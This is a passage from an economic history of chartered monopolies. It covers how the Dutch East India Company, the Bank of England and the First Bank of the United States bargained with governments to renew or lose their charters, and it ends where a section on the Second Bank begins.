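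Critics of the Dutch East India Company's directors published anonymous pamphlets accusing them of enriching themselves. According to one, directors sold the company's silk to each other at a third below what merchants would have paid, then resold it to those merchants. Directors also supplied the company with food, rope and other goods for its ships while earning a 1 per cent commission on the cost of fitting out those ships, so they gained from higher costs both as sellers and as managers. The accusations came from angry opponents, but the directors did not deny trading with the company or dealing in its shares, and replied that the charter did not forbid them to trade with it.

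The shareholders wanted the accounts settled before any renewal and a say in choosing directors, who served for life. They were not trying to end the monopoly, because its profits belonged to them, at least in principle, and opening the trade would have reduced the value of their shares. The merchants who might have wanted open trade were outside the company, and the shareholders' campaign did not represent them.

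The shareholders could put pressure on the government because it was raising money for a second company. The States General had chartered the Dutch West India Company in 1621 to trade and fight in the Atlantic, and the pamphlets discouraged people from investing in it. Subscriptions came in slowly, though the company's military role may also have put off some investors. The VOC's directors planned to invest a million guilders of VOC money in the new company, which gave the shareholders another grievance.

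Holland supported the directors. In July 1622 it banned the best-known pamphlet and offered 400 guilders for the name of the author or printer. On 22 December the States General renewed the charter for twenty-one years from 1623. The same day, Holland barred the protesters from going to court over their rights under the old charter. The States General added further concessions in March 1623, after the directors had secured their renewal.

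| Reform of 1622–23 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Directors to serve three-year terms | Most continued to serve until death |
| Large shareholders to help nominate directors | Each branch followed its own rules, and few shareholders attended in Amsterdam |
| Nine large shareholders to advise the central board | They attended, but many hoped to become directors themselves |
| Shareholders' auditors to inspect the accounts | In 1624 the Amsterdam directors removed the books and declared the matter closed |
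| Directors to need official approval to supply the company | Many of the officials were directors |

The shareholders' most ambitious demand was for the nine representatives to have full votes on the seventeen-member central board. Six of the seven provinces supported this, but Holland blocked it. By 1625 the States General needed the company's help in disputes with France and England, and stopped pressing it for accounts.

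The Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* reports that fixed salaries replaced the directors' commission in 1647. From then on the company presented accounts every four years to inspectors chosen from the shareholders and a committee of the States General. By then the protest had long faded. The company had won a monopoly of nutmeg and mace by conquering the Banda Islands, its trade within Asia was prospering, and regular dividends made shareholders less concerned about how the directors behaved.

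### Buying support with directors' seats

The VOC's monopoly was next due to expire at the end of 1643. The West India Company had received a twenty-four-year monopoly in 1621, according to the charter printed by Salem Press, so both monopolies needed renewal in the mid-1640s. The West India Company was in serious financial trouble after years of war in Brazil, and its supporters proposed merging the two companies. The VOC's directors did not want to take on its losses and managed to stay separate.

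According to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, a popular account, the company paid the States General 1.5 million guilders in 1647 to renew its charter until 1672. That was sixty times the 1602 fee, and the company probably paid it partly to avoid the merger. The Nationaal Archief dates the renewal to 1642. The two dates may mark the start and end of the bargaining, since the new salaries and accounting rules date from 1647 and some directors appointed under the deal could not take their seats until 1648. If so, the company kept its monopoly for more than three years after its charter expired while politicians argued over the terms.

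Those seats were also among the concessions made to secure renewal. In theory the States General needed the agreement of all the provinces, and each province had to settle differences among its own cities. This should have made it difficult to renew a fixed-term charter, but opponents who could block renewal could also agree to it in exchange for a seat. Haarlem and Leiden each obtained a director in Amsterdam, Alkmaar got one who alternated between two northern branches, and the provinces of Overijssel and Groningen could each appoint one too. Gouda obtained a seat in 1665, seven years before the charter was due to end, and the nobility of Holland obtained two in 1696.

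Dutch cities that might have campaigned against the monopoly, as English ports outside London later did, instead received a share in running the company. Each bargain over renewal left fewer politicians with a reason to oppose the next renewal.

In wartime the States General sometimes also asked for money or naval support. According to the Nationaal Archief, the company's methods and its position in Asia entered the renewal debates only late in the eighteenth century, and even then drew little real criticism. The government continued to enforce the monopoly strictly.

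### What ending the monopoly would have required

The accounting of 1612 was probably the best opportunity to end the monopoly. Investors could have withdrawn without any politician's agreement, and merchants such as Le Maire were eager to enter the trade. But if the company had failed, the States General would have lost its main weapon in Asia and needed another way to pay for forts, soldiers and warships there.

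Contemporaries proposed alternatives. During the merger talks of 1602, officials considered creating a government department that would license private voyages and use the fees to pay for the war. A draft charter for the West India Company that Holland circulated in 1606 would have made a separate public body responsible for war. In 1622 one of the protesting shareholders proposed that the state maintain the VOC's forts and recover the cost through tolls and licences. The company had built its forts in the name of the States General, and its governors swore loyalty to the state as well as to the company, so transferring the forts to the state would have had some legal basis.

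All these plans depended on the state collecting enough revenue from private merchants to pay for their defense. Relying on that revenue during a war would have been considerably risky. Without reliable accounts, outsiders also could not reliably estimate what the forts cost or how much revenue the trade could provide.

The state would also have needed decision-makers with less to gain from the company. City governments appointed its directors, and usually two or three of Amsterdam's four mayors were directors. From 1749 the stadholder, the Republic's hereditary chief officer, was the company's director-general and chose new directors from lists of three candidates. These ties let the state use the company for its own purposes, but they also meant that many of those deciding on renewal would have lost influence if the charter had ended.

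### Insolvency and nationalisation

The company weakened long before its credit failed. It sent out about 3,000 ships between 1700 and 1795, compared with nearly 1,700 in the previous century. But its trade with Japan almost ended, and its operations in Asia lost money year after year. Sales at home covered the losses, but its reserves gradually shrank.

War with Britain cut off those sales in 1780. No ships came back from Asia, and the company could hold no major auctions. It quickly lost its credit and fell deep into debt. After the war it survived only with government support, so letting it close would now have put public money at risk as well as the Asian trade.

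Reform came slowly despite government support. In 1786 Holland wanted to add directors in Amsterdam and Zeeland to oversee business in Asia. Zeeland refused to have any, so Amsterdam got six, and Zeeland did not accept their new department until 1790.

French troops invaded in 1795, and the Batavian Republic replaced the old political system. On 24 December the States General decreed the directors' removal, and on 1 March 1796 a committee of twenty-one took over the company. The charter remained in force until the end of 1799. The Nationaal Archief describes its end as a revocation on 1 January 1800. Whether it lapsed or the government revoked it made little practical difference, because the state already ran the business. Europe was still at war, and the end of the charter brought no drastic change in how the Dutch traded with Asia.

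## The Bank of England's charters, 1694 to 1844

The Bank of England's charter continued until Parliament gave notice and repaid what the government owed the Bank, whereas the Dutch East India Company needed the States General to renew its charter each time a term ran out. Parliament still renewed the Bank's charter nine times between 1694 and 1844, often years before it needed to. In the last twenty of those years, Parliament also took away parts of the Bank's privilege, and the Bank continued to operate.

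### The founding bargain

The Bank's founders lent the government £1.2 million in 1694, when it was struggling to borrow because lenders doubted that the new regime would last. In return they received £100,000 a year, made up of £96,000 in interest at 8 per cent and £4,000 for management costs. Parliament could end the arrangement after eleven years by giving twelve months' notice and repaying the loan.

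Parliament set conditions in the founding statute, printed in British History Online's *An Act for granting to theire Majesties severall Rates and Duties*. Nobody could subscribe more than £20,000, and the subscribers would become a corporation only if they had put up at least half of the total by 1 August. If the Bank borrowed more than £1.2 million without Parliament's permission, its members would be personally liable for the debt. Parliament also barred the Bank from trading in goods because it feared the Bank would monopolise them.

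Parliament gave the Bank no monopoly of banking at this stage. The Bank acquired exclusive rights later, as rivals appeared.

### The six-partner rule

Parliament created the Bank of England's first rival in the session of 1695–96, when it passed *An Act for continuing to His Majesty certaine Duties upon Salt* (British History Online). The Act also established a National Land Bank to raise another war loan. The Land Bank's promoters could not find the money, and it never opened. But the Bank of England had learned that its charter did not stop Parliament from creating a competitor. When the government needed more help in 1697, the Bank obtained Parliament's promise not to set up any other bank.

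The promise covered only new banks created by Parliament. Large partnerships and companies chartered for other business could still issue notes without Parliament's approval. The economist J. R. McCulloch, in his *Historical Sketch of the Bank of England* (1831), repeats a report that a mining company, the Mine Adventure, had begun issuing notes.

In 1708–9 Parliament barred any other corporation, and any partnership of more than six people, from borrowing money in England on notes payable on demand or within six months for as long as the Bank existed. Banks then raised most of their funds by issuing notes, so the rule effectively prevented other large banks from operating in England. Small partnerships could still issue notes, and by 1813 England had more than 700 country banks.

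### The nine renewals

*Paying for Privilege* (Broz and Grossman 2003) is the main modern study of these renewals. The table combines its figures with McCulloch's. The new date, always 1 August, is the earliest on which Parliament could give twelve months' notice, so the privilege could end a year later at the earliest.

| Renewal | What the Bank provided | Interest it received | New date for notice | Years left before the old date | Was Britain at war? |
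|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 | About £800,000 of government debt taken over | 8% | 1710 | 8 | Yes |
| 1708–9 | £400,000 lent | None | 1732 | 1 | Yes |
| 1713 | £1.2 million of Exchequer bills kept in circulation | 3%, plus £8,000 a year | 1742 | 19 | Just ended |
| 1742 | £1.6 million lent | None | 1764 | 0 | Yes |
| 1764 | £110,000 given, and £1 million lent for two years | 3% on the loan | 1786 | 0 | No |
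| 1781 | £2 million lent for three years | 3% | 1812 | 5 | Yes |
| 1800 | £3 million lent for six years | None | 1833 | 12 | Yes |
| 1833 | £120,000 a year off its fees for managing the national debt | No new loan | 1855, with a break after ten years | 0 | No |
| 1844 | £180,000 a year, replacing the £120,000 | No new loan | 1855 | 11 | No |

In 1697 the Bank let people buy £1,001,171 of new shares, paying four-fifths of the price in government debt that was trading at a discount of 40 per cent or more, rather than lending new cash. In 1708–9 it also cancelled £1.78 million of Exchequer bills in exchange for a permanent debt at 6 per cent. In the *Public Debt Act 1712* it agreed again to keep such bills in circulation, which meant exchanging them for cash whenever a holder asked.

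The journalist James Grant, in *The Great Metropolis*, describes the £1 million loan of 1764 as interest-free, but Broz and Grossman give the rate as 3 per cent.

In 1833 the government repaid a quarter of its debt to the Bank, £3,671,700 out of £14,686,800, leaving the £11 million that was still outstanding in 1844. Parliament had reserved the right to reconsider the charter at about that time, though Broz and Grossman count the 1844 renewal as eleven years early.

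### The price of the 1742 renewal

Before 1742 the government paid the Bank 6 per cent on £1.6 million of debt, or £96,000 a year. The Bank then lent another £1.6 million without interest. The government now owed £3.2 million but still paid £96,000 a year, or 3 per cent.

*The Bank of England's profits across 300 years* (Anson and Capie, 2022) values this concession at £80,000 a year by applying the 5 per cent that the Bank could charge on loans to £1.6 million. The Bank's profits were about £500,000 a year, so on this estimate it gave up the equivalent of 16 per cent of them to renew its privilege.

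This is probably too high. The Bank could have earned £80,000 only if private borrowers had wanted another £1.6 million at 5 per cent, and Anson and Capie themselves describe its private business before 1760 as very small. It would more likely have bought other government debt. At 3 per cent, the rate the East India Company accepted on its 1744 loan, the concession cost £48,000 a year, or about a tenth of profits.

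The next renewal, in 1764, cost the Bank much less. The Bank's gift of £110,000, spread over the twenty-two years to 1786 at 3 per cent interest, equals about £6,900 a year, less than 2 per cent of its 1764 profits of £414,000. The two-year loan added little to the cost. But the 1742 loan was permanent, so the Bank still bore its cost after 1764.

Ministers bargained without knowing what the privilege was worth. The Bank kept its accounts secret even from its shareholders, who knew only the dividend. Anson and Capie find little evidence that anyone used actual profit figures in the negotiations. In the debate of 1781, Sir George Savile, an MP for Yorkshire, attributed all the Bank's profits to its charter, while William Ewer, the Bank's governor, credited the industry and management of its directors. Both were guessing to some extent, since nobody had seen the Bank operate without the privilege.

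### Why governments renewed early

Apart from 1844, every renewal of the Bank's charter before its guaranteed term ended came during a war or just after one, and the two clearly peacetime renewals, in 1764 and 1833, came only when the term ended. Governments renewed the charter early because they needed money, which they could raise at once by selling the Bank a longer guarantee.

In 1781 the prime minister, Lord North, was trying to pay for the American war. He wanted to use the Bank's £2 million loan to reduce the navy's debt, which he said "hung like a millstone on the neck of public credit". He estimated the total benefit to the public at £300,000 to £500,000. Savile said the public would get only £150,000 for a privilege he thought worth several millions. The £150,000 matches the saving from borrowing £2 million for three years at 3 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent.

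Savile also objected to the timing. The old guarantee had five years to run, and he expected the government to get better terms after the war. The Commons approved the renewal by 109 votes to 30. North needed the money immediately, and the extension he was selling, from 1786 to 1812, would affect later ministers.

It is not clear who proposed the bargain of 1781, but the government proposed the one in 1800. When a member of Parliament asked William Pitt about the plan's origin, he replied that he had drawn it up himself and then submitted it to the Bank. Under the plan, the Bank lent the government £3 million without interest for six years, which saved the government £150,000 a year compared with borrowing at 5 per cent.

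The Bank had its own reasons to agree to early renewal. A wartime government was unlikely to look closely at the privilege, and the directors avoided negotiating as the date approached. They could also ask for protection against new competitors, as they did in 1697 and 1708–9. On average, Bank shares fell somewhat before a renewal and rose afterwards.

Broz and Grossman test the link with government finance statistically. They estimate how the chance of a new charter in any year depended on the budget balance, measured as the surplus or deficit divided by revenue plus spending. When the balance worsened by one percentage point, the chance of a renewal rose by about 7 per cent. Their estimate implies that the chance was roughly twice as high in a typical war year as in an average year. They conclude that a typical wartime deficit raised the chance by half, but half is how much it falls from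 a typical war year to an average one.

They also find that a 1 per cent rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year raised the chance of renewal by 13 per cent. They suggest that governments saw high prices as a sign of excessive profit and wanted a larger share of it. This result is less convincing, because investors who expected a renewal might have bought shares in advance. Both estimates rest on only nine renewals, but the dates and what North said support the one for deficits.

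Bogart found that after 1744 governments left the East India Company's monopoly alone until its guarantee expired. They did not leave the Bank's privileges alone in the same way, but neither renewal took away anything the Bank already had. Pitt offered the Bank twenty-one more years of privilege, and his successors were still bound by this extension when they wanted to change the banking laws in the 1820s.

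### Whether the government could afford to end the charter

The notice clause gave Parliament no real power over the Bank if Parliament could never have found the money to repay it. Broz and Grossman accept that ending the charter would have been costly. The government would have had to repay the debt and do without the Bank's help in raising loans, and investors in any replacement would have demanded a higher return because Parliament might close that too.

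The size of the debt was not always the main difficulty. The original loan was about a quarter of the government's annual revenue in the late 1690s. By 1790 the debt was £11.7 million, about two-thirds of annual revenue. By 1810 it was less than a quarter, even including the loan of 1800, because revenue had grown so much.

The government could borrow elsewhere to repay the Bank, so the cost of ending the charter depended largely on interest rates. In 1781 the government was paying the Bank 3 per cent. If new loans cost 5.5 per cent, as Savile's figure implies, replacing the whole debt would have added about £290,000 to its annual interest bill. Repayment was therefore most expensive in wartime, when ministers usually wanted to bargain.

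Repaying government creditors was much more practical in peacetime. In 1749 the government could borrow cheaply enough to repay any who refused a lower interest rate. The Bank agreed to reduce the rate on £8,486,800 of debt from 4 per cent to 3.5 and then 3 per cent, which eventually saved the government about £85,000 a year. Parliament did not extend the charter in return.

Finding a replacement for the Bank was harder. The Land Bank had failed to raise its capital, whereas the East India Company's rivals raised £2 million in 1698. By the late eighteenth century the Bank managed nearly all of the long-term national debt and lent the government money until taxes came in. O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, estimate that the Bank itself usually held more than a tenth of the debt. A government at war could not wait the years a new institution would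 have needed to take over this work.

The Bank did not behave as if it feared closure. O'Brien and Palma find that it refused the government credit several times, including in 1783, when it could do so safely because it had secured its charter two years earlier until 1812. But during the war with revolutionary France, the directors gave way to Pitt's demands for money. They warned him in 1796 that another foreign loan would probably "prove fatal to the Bank of England", but kept lending. Their charter was still secure, so they were probably less worried about losing it than about the damage a refusal would do during a war. The next year the Bank ran so short of gold that the government ordered it to stop paying its notes in coin.

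The government also had power over the Bank because it was the Bank's largest customer. In 1807 a Commons committee pointed out that the Bank held an average of about £11 million of public money and paid no interest on it. The Bank agreed to leave the £3 million loan of 1800 interest-free until after the war. In 1808 it also cut its fee for managing the national debt from £450 per million to £340 on the first £600 million and £300 on the rest. The cut on the first £600 million alone saved £66,000 a year. Parliament obtained these concessions while the Bank's guarantee still ran to 1833.

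The government's threat not to renew the Bank's charter was empty during most wars, because it would have had to repay its debt to the Bank, but this was not always so. Closing the Bank would have been very disruptive at almost any time after the early eighteenth century. Reducing its privilege was far easier, because the government could keep its banker and leave the debt in place.

### Joint-stock banks after the crisis of 1825

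The six-partner rule protected the Bank from large competitors, but it left much of England dependent on small banks that often failed. About a third of private banks stopped payment in 1792–93, and 240 country banks did so between 1814 and 1816. In late 1825 more than seventy banks collapsed within six weeks. The surviving banks drew gold from the Bank of England and nearly emptied its vaults.

Many people blamed the crisis partly on the weakness of the country banks. In 1826 Parliament allowed banks with any number of partners to issue notes, as long as they had no office within sixty-five miles of London. Partners remained individually liable for all their bank's debts. The Bank kept its protection in London, where most of its business was, and began opening branches in towns such as Manchester, Birmingham and Liverpool.

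According to McCulloch, Parliament made this change with the Bank's consent. It could have legislated without asking, but the renewal of 1800 had given the Bank a guarantee until 1833, and breaking it would have made future promises less valuable. Pitt's early renewal therefore gave the Bank a say in how Parliament responded to a banking crisis twenty-five years later.

McCulloch doubted that the reform would achieve much. He argued that England already had many well-funded banks, and that weak ones would keep issuing notes unless the law made every issuer deposit security for its notes. The Act did not require this, so larger banks could reduce the danger only where they displaced the small ones.

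### The inquiry of 1832 and the Act of 1833

With the guarantee about to end, the Commons appointed a secret committee in May 1832 to consider whether to renew the charter. Lord Althorp, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, chaired it. The committee asked whether one bank should issue all of London's notes or several should compete, which of the Bank's privileges a single issuer needed, and whether the law should make banks publish their accounts.

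The committee questioned directors of the Bank, private and country bankers, and merchants. John Horsley Palmer, the Bank's governor, explained that the directors tried to keep gold worth about a third of what the Bank owed on notes and deposits, and to let the amount of notes rise or fall as the public brought in gold or took it out. The committee published the evidence along with figures from the Bank's accounts, but considered the information too incomplete for a firm recommendation on any of its questions.

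McCulloch had argued for a single issuer the year before. He reasoned that if several banks issued notes in London, one of them could expand its lending and cause a drain of gold that hurt them all. A single bank would suffer from its own mistakes and so would have good reason to avoid them. The crisis of 1825 counts against this argument, because the Bank had every reason to restrict its notes in 1824 but, as McCulloch admitted, failed to do so for more than a year.

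Anson and Capie quote a letter from the 1833 negotiations in which the Bank told the Chancellor that the government had no "just or equitable right" to share in the profits of the Bank's private business. The Bank agreed instead to charge less for managing the national debt.

Parliament kept the Bank as the only large issuer of notes in and around London, but confirmed that joint-stock banks could open there if they took deposits and issued no notes. The rule of 1708–9 had never clearly forbidden this, since it covered only borrowing on notes and other short-term bills, but for more than a century bankers had assumed that the authorities would stop anyone who tried. The London and Westminster Bank opened in 1834, and deposit banking eventually became a much larger business than issuing notes.

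In exchange, the *Bank of England Act, 1833* made the Bank's notes legal tender from August 1834, as long as the Bank itself paid gold for them on demand. Country banks could then pay their customers in these notes, which made the notes more useful and reduced the risk of another rush for gold.

Broz and Grossman's model does not predict the renewal of 1833. They suggest that by then the government could borrow easily elsewhere, and that members of Parliament cared more about how the Bank managed the currency than about what it would lend. This probably also made it easier to reduce the Bank's privilege, whereas North and Pitt had needed its money too badly to ask for competition as well.

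### The Act of 1844

Critics still objected to a private company profiting from the nation's currency. The economist David Ricardo, who told the Commons in 1822 that "every farthing made by the Bank ought to belong to the public", had proposed having a public body issue notes instead. Financial trouble in the 1830s brought his plan new support. According to *The Bank of England, 1694-2017* (Goodhart, 2018), the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, offered his cabinet three choices in 1844: leave everything as it was, adopt Ricardo's plan, or divide the Bank into two departments, one for issuing notes and one for ordinary banking.

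The cabinet chose to divide the Bank. Peel had already discussed the idea with the governor and deputy governor, who wrote an outline close to the final Act. The division met much of the demand for a controlled currency while letting the Bank continue to issue notes.

Under the 1844 Act, the Issue Department could issue £14 million of notes backed by government debt and other securities, and had to hold gold or silver for every pound beyond that. The Bank also paid the Treasury £180,000 a year and could keep any further profit from the notes. Parliament limited how the Bank used its privilege, but made the privilege more exclusive by barring new issuers of notes. As existing issuers closed or merged, the Bank would gradually become the only one in England and Wales.

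These changes did the Bank little financial harm. Anson and Capie's figures show gross profits fluctuating between about £1 million and £1.5 million a year from 1820 to 1870, with no lasting fall after any of the three Acts. The Bank had lost parts of its monopoly, but it still had the government's business and could lend to a growing economy.

Parliament described the privileges of 1844 as lasting "for a limited Period", but it did not give notice to end them when it first could, in August 1855, and it never needed to renew the charter again. The Bank remained a private company until 1946, when the government nationalised it and gave the shareholders Treasury stock that paid the same income.

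## The First Bank of the United States and the failed renewal of 1811

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, modelled the First Bank of the United States on the Bank of England. Unlike the Bank of England's, its charter was set to expire on a fixed date, 4 March 1811.

### The charter of 1791

*The First and Second Banks of the United States* (Holdsworth and Dewey, 1910) describes the terms of the Bank's charter. The Bank had a capital of $10 million. The federal government bought a fifth of the shares with a loan from the Bank, repayable over ten years. The government accepted the Bank's notes for taxes, and Congress promised to create no other bank before the charter ended, though states could still charter as many banks as they liked. The Bank paid no bonus for these rights. It could not charge more than 6 per cent interest, and the Treasury Secretary could demand a statement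 of its condition as often as once a week.

James Madison, a House member from Virginia, led the opposition. He argued mainly that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank. In his speech *The Bank Bill, House of Representatives*, he added that a national bank would indirectly defeat any state bank in the same place. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *The First Bank of the United States*, he also thought a twenty-year charter was too long for an untried institution in so young a country. He told the House that twenty years in the United States were like a century elsewhere, and that nobody could foresee what would happen in that time.

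The Senate postponed motions to shorten the Bank's term to seven years and to extend it to March 1815. It rejected a clause that would have let Congress abolish the Bank after 4 May 1802. By that date Thomas Jefferson was president, and his Republicans had replaced Hamilton's Federalists in power. In 1803 he described the Bank as deadly hostile to the Constitution. The fixed term therefore protected the Bank during Jefferson's eight years in office, because it did not need to ask for renewal in that time.

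### The request for renewal

The shareholders applied for renewal in the spring of 1808, three years before the charter expired. Congress referred the request to Albert Gallatin, Treasury Secretary under Jefferson and then Madison. In March 1809 he recommended renewal because the Bank kept public money safe, moved it around the country without charge and could lend to the government.

Gallatin also estimated what the charter was worth. The Bank paid dividends of about 8.5 per cent when the market rate of interest was 6 per cent. He put the profit from its privileges at $250,000 a year, which for another twenty years would be worth nearly $2.9 million if paid in advance. He thought the Bank would pay at most $1.25 million of this, and he preferred other terms. Under his plan, the Bank's capital would triple to $30 million, and the government could borrow up to $18 million. States could buy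 half of the capital and appoint some directors of their local branches.

Gallatin's plan might have won over the states, much as the Dutch East India Company had won over provinces and cities by giving them directors' seats, but Congress did not adopt it. A House bill of April 1810 would have required the bank to pay the $1.25 million bonus, lend the government up to $5 million at three months' notice, and pay interest on large government deposits. The House debated the bill on 13 April and took it no further.

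The renewal does not seem to have failed over price. The Bank's agents had told a committee that they could offer a loan, a sum of money or new shares, but the government was at peace and had little need for the money. Under the Republicans, the Treasury had asked the Bank for help only once, and in 1810 it borrowed less than it had first arranged. By contrast, the British governments that sold early renewals to the Bank of England had usually been paying for a war.

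When the House failed to act, the Bank began calling in loans to prepare for closure, and other Philadelphia banks followed. Borrowers suffered, and opponents accused the Bank of squeezing them to frighten Congress. The Bank then agreed with the state banks to keep lending until the last moment. This eased the pressure but left the Bank poorly prepared to close when it applied again for renewal in December 1810, less than three months before the charter expired.

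Madison was now president and no longer objected to the Bank. Cowen explains in *The First Bank of the United States* that Madison believed precedent had settled the constitutional question. Congress and successive presidents had accepted the Bank for twenty years, and Jefferson himself had signed the law that let it open a branch in New Orleans.

### The two votes

On 24 January 1811, the House voted 65 to 64 to postpone the renewal bill indefinitely. The Senate split 17 to 17 on 20 February, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank.

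Clinton voted yes on a Senate motion to strike out the bill's enacting clause, which would kill the bill, though historians often describe him as voting "no". Econlib's *Bank Controversies (in U. S. History)* records that the motion passed only because of his casting vote. If he had abstained, the motion would have failed and the bill would have survived that day.

The bill would then have needed a majority to pass the Senate, and another 17–17 vote would have defeated it even if Clinton had not voted. The House would also have had to reverse itself, since renewal had to pass both chambers.

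The Bank might have survived under a charter with no end date. Opponents had bare majorities in both chambers, counting Clinton's vote, so they could perhaps have passed a law to abolish it. But Madison could have vetoed that law, and they were far short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Because the charter was expiring, they did not need his signature. Some members who were willing to let the charter lapse might also have hesitated to abolish the Bank.

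### Why the Bank lost

The votes were so close that anything that changed one member's mind could have changed the outcome. Several explanations can therefore be right at once, though some account for more of the opposition than others.

The constitutional objection was at least partly sincere. After losing the renewal votes, the Bank asked for two more years just to wind up its affairs. A House committee agreed that the extra time would help, but refused because it thought Congress had never had the power to create the Bank. A Senate committee led by Henry Clay refused on the same ground, though it also worried that the Bank would use the time to seek a longer extension.

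Members did not oppose banks in general. According to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the House voted 90 to 23 on 31 January to continue the charter of the Bank of Alexandria, and 70 to 35 on 11 February to charter a second bank there. Alexandria was then part of the District of Columbia, where Congress made local law, so a member could support these banks and still consider a national one unconstitutional.

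Foreign shareholders held about $7.2 million of the Bank's stock. William Duane, editor of the *Aurora*, a Republican newspaper in Philadelphia, called the Bank subservient to British interests. Cowen rejects this charge because foreigners could not elect directors. The charter was slightly less strict than that. It barred foreigners from serving as directors and from voting by proxy, so a shareholder in London had to cross the Atlantic to vote.

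The government had helped to create the problem of foreign ownership. It sold its own shares between 1796 and 1802 to repay what it owed the Bank, and it sold the last of them to Barings, the London bankers, at a profit of about $400,000. Gallatin pointed out that closing the Bank would send the whole $7.2 million that foreigners had invested abroad at once, while renewal would send only the dividends, about $600,000 a year. He also suggested selling new shares to Americans to pay off the foreigners. Foreign ownership was an effective argument in the newspapers, but it was a better reason to change the charter than to end it.

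Party mattered more. The Republicans had a majority, and Holdsworth and Dewey report that even the Bank's opponents admitted its fate was a party question. House members also largely split along the same ideological lines as in their other votes. This pattern cannot show whether they acted from principle or party loyalty, since the two usually went together.

But the Bank would have lost easily if every Republican had opposed it. Almost all the Federalists supported it, and enough Republicans joined them to bring the vote within one. Gallatin later blamed the defeat partly on Republicans who were personal enemies of Madison or himself, including the Clintons and the Smiths of Maryland. He was on the losing side, so his explanation may be self-serving, but it fits George Clinton's casting vote against the Bank.

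### The state banks

When Hamilton proposed the Bank, only three banks operated in the United States. By 1811 there were 88 by Gallatin's count, or 117 according to the encyclopedia article *Bank of the United States*. These banks had reasons to want the national bank closed.

The first was the government's business. The Treasury had $1.9 million on deposit with the Bank and its branches in January 1811, and the Bank could lend this money. Agents of the state banks were in Washington before the vote, hoping to get these deposits.

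The second was the Bank's influence over their lending. As Hill explains in *The First Bank of the United States*, the Bank collected state banks' notes in the course of its business. When it wanted to slow the growth of credit, it presented the notes for gold or silver, which forced the state banks to lend less. Lomazoff (2012), in *Turning (Into) “The Great Regulating Wheel”*, traces how the Bank began as a financial helper to the government and then acquired this second role. He attributes the change to genuine concern about the supply of bank credit. When Congress considered renewal in 1811, the Bank therefore had powers that Congress had not clearly intended to grant in 1791.

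Many state banks asked Congress to renew the charter. The directors of the Bank of New York said that the national bank helped merchants in a crisis more than state banks could. Four Philadelphia banks warned of general distress if the national bank closed. Their warning may have been sincere, because a sudden liquidation could have ruined their own borrowers. Gallatin recalled that rival banks opposed renewal in only a few cities.

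State governments were probably more important opponents. They had begun charging local banks a fee, called a bonus, for their charters, so a federal bank competed with the banks that paid them. Pennsylvania's legislature told the state's members of Congress to vote against renewal, even though the Bank's head office was in Philadelphia. Virginia, Massachusetts and Maryland also sent resolutions against renewal. State legislatures chose US senators at that time, so their instructions had some force in the Senate, which divided evenly on renewal.

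The state banks also made it less risky to vote against renewal. Gallatin admitted that the Treasury could use them instead of the Bank, though less conveniently and safely. It did not have that option in 1791. The constitutional objections and the Bank's Federalist ties dated from its founding, but by 1811 its opponents had a majority party and a workable substitute.

### Closing the Bank

The Bank closed on 3 March 1811. Within six months, its trustees collected about half of its $14.6 million in loans without causing the collapse its supporters had predicted. By September the government had divided its deposits among 21 banks. Gallatin reported in December that the government had no difficulty moving public money and collected revenue as well as before everywhere except Norfolk and Savannah.

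Shareholders had received 88 per cent of the face value of their stock by October 1812 and a total of 109 per cent by 1834. Discounted for the delay, these payments were worth about 97 per cent of face value on the day the charter expired. The shares had once sold for 156 per cent, so investors recovered most of their capital but lost the premium they had paid for the bank's privilege. They received no buyout like the one given to the East India Company's shareholders in 1833.

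The trustees also tried to keep the business alive by offering Pennsylvania $500,000 for a twenty-year state charter, but the offer only persuaded people that banking was enormously profitable and that many small banks should share the gains. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and the largest shareholder, bought the building in 1812 and opened a private bank there with the old staff and most of the old customers. Much of the local business therefore survived, but without the national network of branches.

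### War without a national bank

The United States declared war on Britain in June 1812, fifteen months after the charter expired. In 1814 banks in most of the country stopped exchanging their notes for coin. Notes began to trade below face value outside the area where they were issued, and the Treasury struggled to move money between regions.

Gallatin argued in 1831 that closing the Bank had contributed a great deal to this. New banks had rushed to fill the gap, and nobody restrained their note issues.

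| Year | Banks | Notes in circulation | Gold and silver held | Notes per dollar of coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1811 | First Bank and 88 state banks | $28.1 million | $15.4 million | $1.82 |
| 1815 | 208 state banks | $45.5 million | $17.0 million | $2.68 |
| 1816 | 246 state banks | $68.0 million | $19.0 million | $3.58 |

He believed that the Bank could have delayed the suspension, and that six months would have been enough because peace came within that time. His figures support only part of this argument. More than half of the increase in notes came between 1815 and 1816, after banks had stopped paying coin, so the increase was at least partly a result of the suspension. State banks had also multiplied quickly while the First Bank was open.

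The War of 1812 itself caused much of the financial damage. Liberty Fund's *Thomas Jefferson and The National Bank Question Yet Again* attributes the inflation of bank notes to the government's heavy borrowing, which led private banks to extend more credit. Econlib adds that trade collapsed, and customs revenue with it, and that coin left the country to pay for smuggled goods. Federalist newspapers in New England attacked the war loans so fiercely that government agents had to promise to keep lenders' names secret.

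A surviving national bank could have met only a small part of the government's needs. The federal debt rose by about $82 million between 1812 and 1816. The $5 million loan in the bill of 1810 would have covered 6 per cent of that, and even the $18 million in Gallatin's plan would have covered only 22 per cent. Having a national bank also did not guarantee payment in coin during a war, since the Bank of England had suspended such payments in 1797. The charter's expiry is unlikely to have caused the crisis, but it probably made it worse, mainly by removing a check on state banks and the branches that moved public money.

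The timing of the charter's expiry was still unlucky. If the Senate had adopted the 1815 expiry date proposed in 1791, the Bank would have operated throughout the War of 1812, and Congress would have debated renewal when the government badly needed a bank.

Replacing the Bank was much harder than letting it expire. In October 1814 Treasury Secretary Alexander Dallas proposed a new national bank that would have to lend the government $30 million. The Senate passed a version in December, but the Speaker's casting vote defeated it in the House. Madison set aside the constitutional question but vetoed a compromise bill in January 1815 because he thought it would not help the government enough. Another bill failed in the House by one vote in February.

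Congress finally chartered a new national bank after the War of 1812. Voteview records that the House passed the bill by 80 votes to 71 on 14 March 1816, and it became law on 10 April. By then the old party divisions had broken down, and local economic interests explained members' votes much better than they had in 1811. The new charter, like the first, ran for twenty years.

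## The Second Bank of the United States and Jackson's veto of 1832

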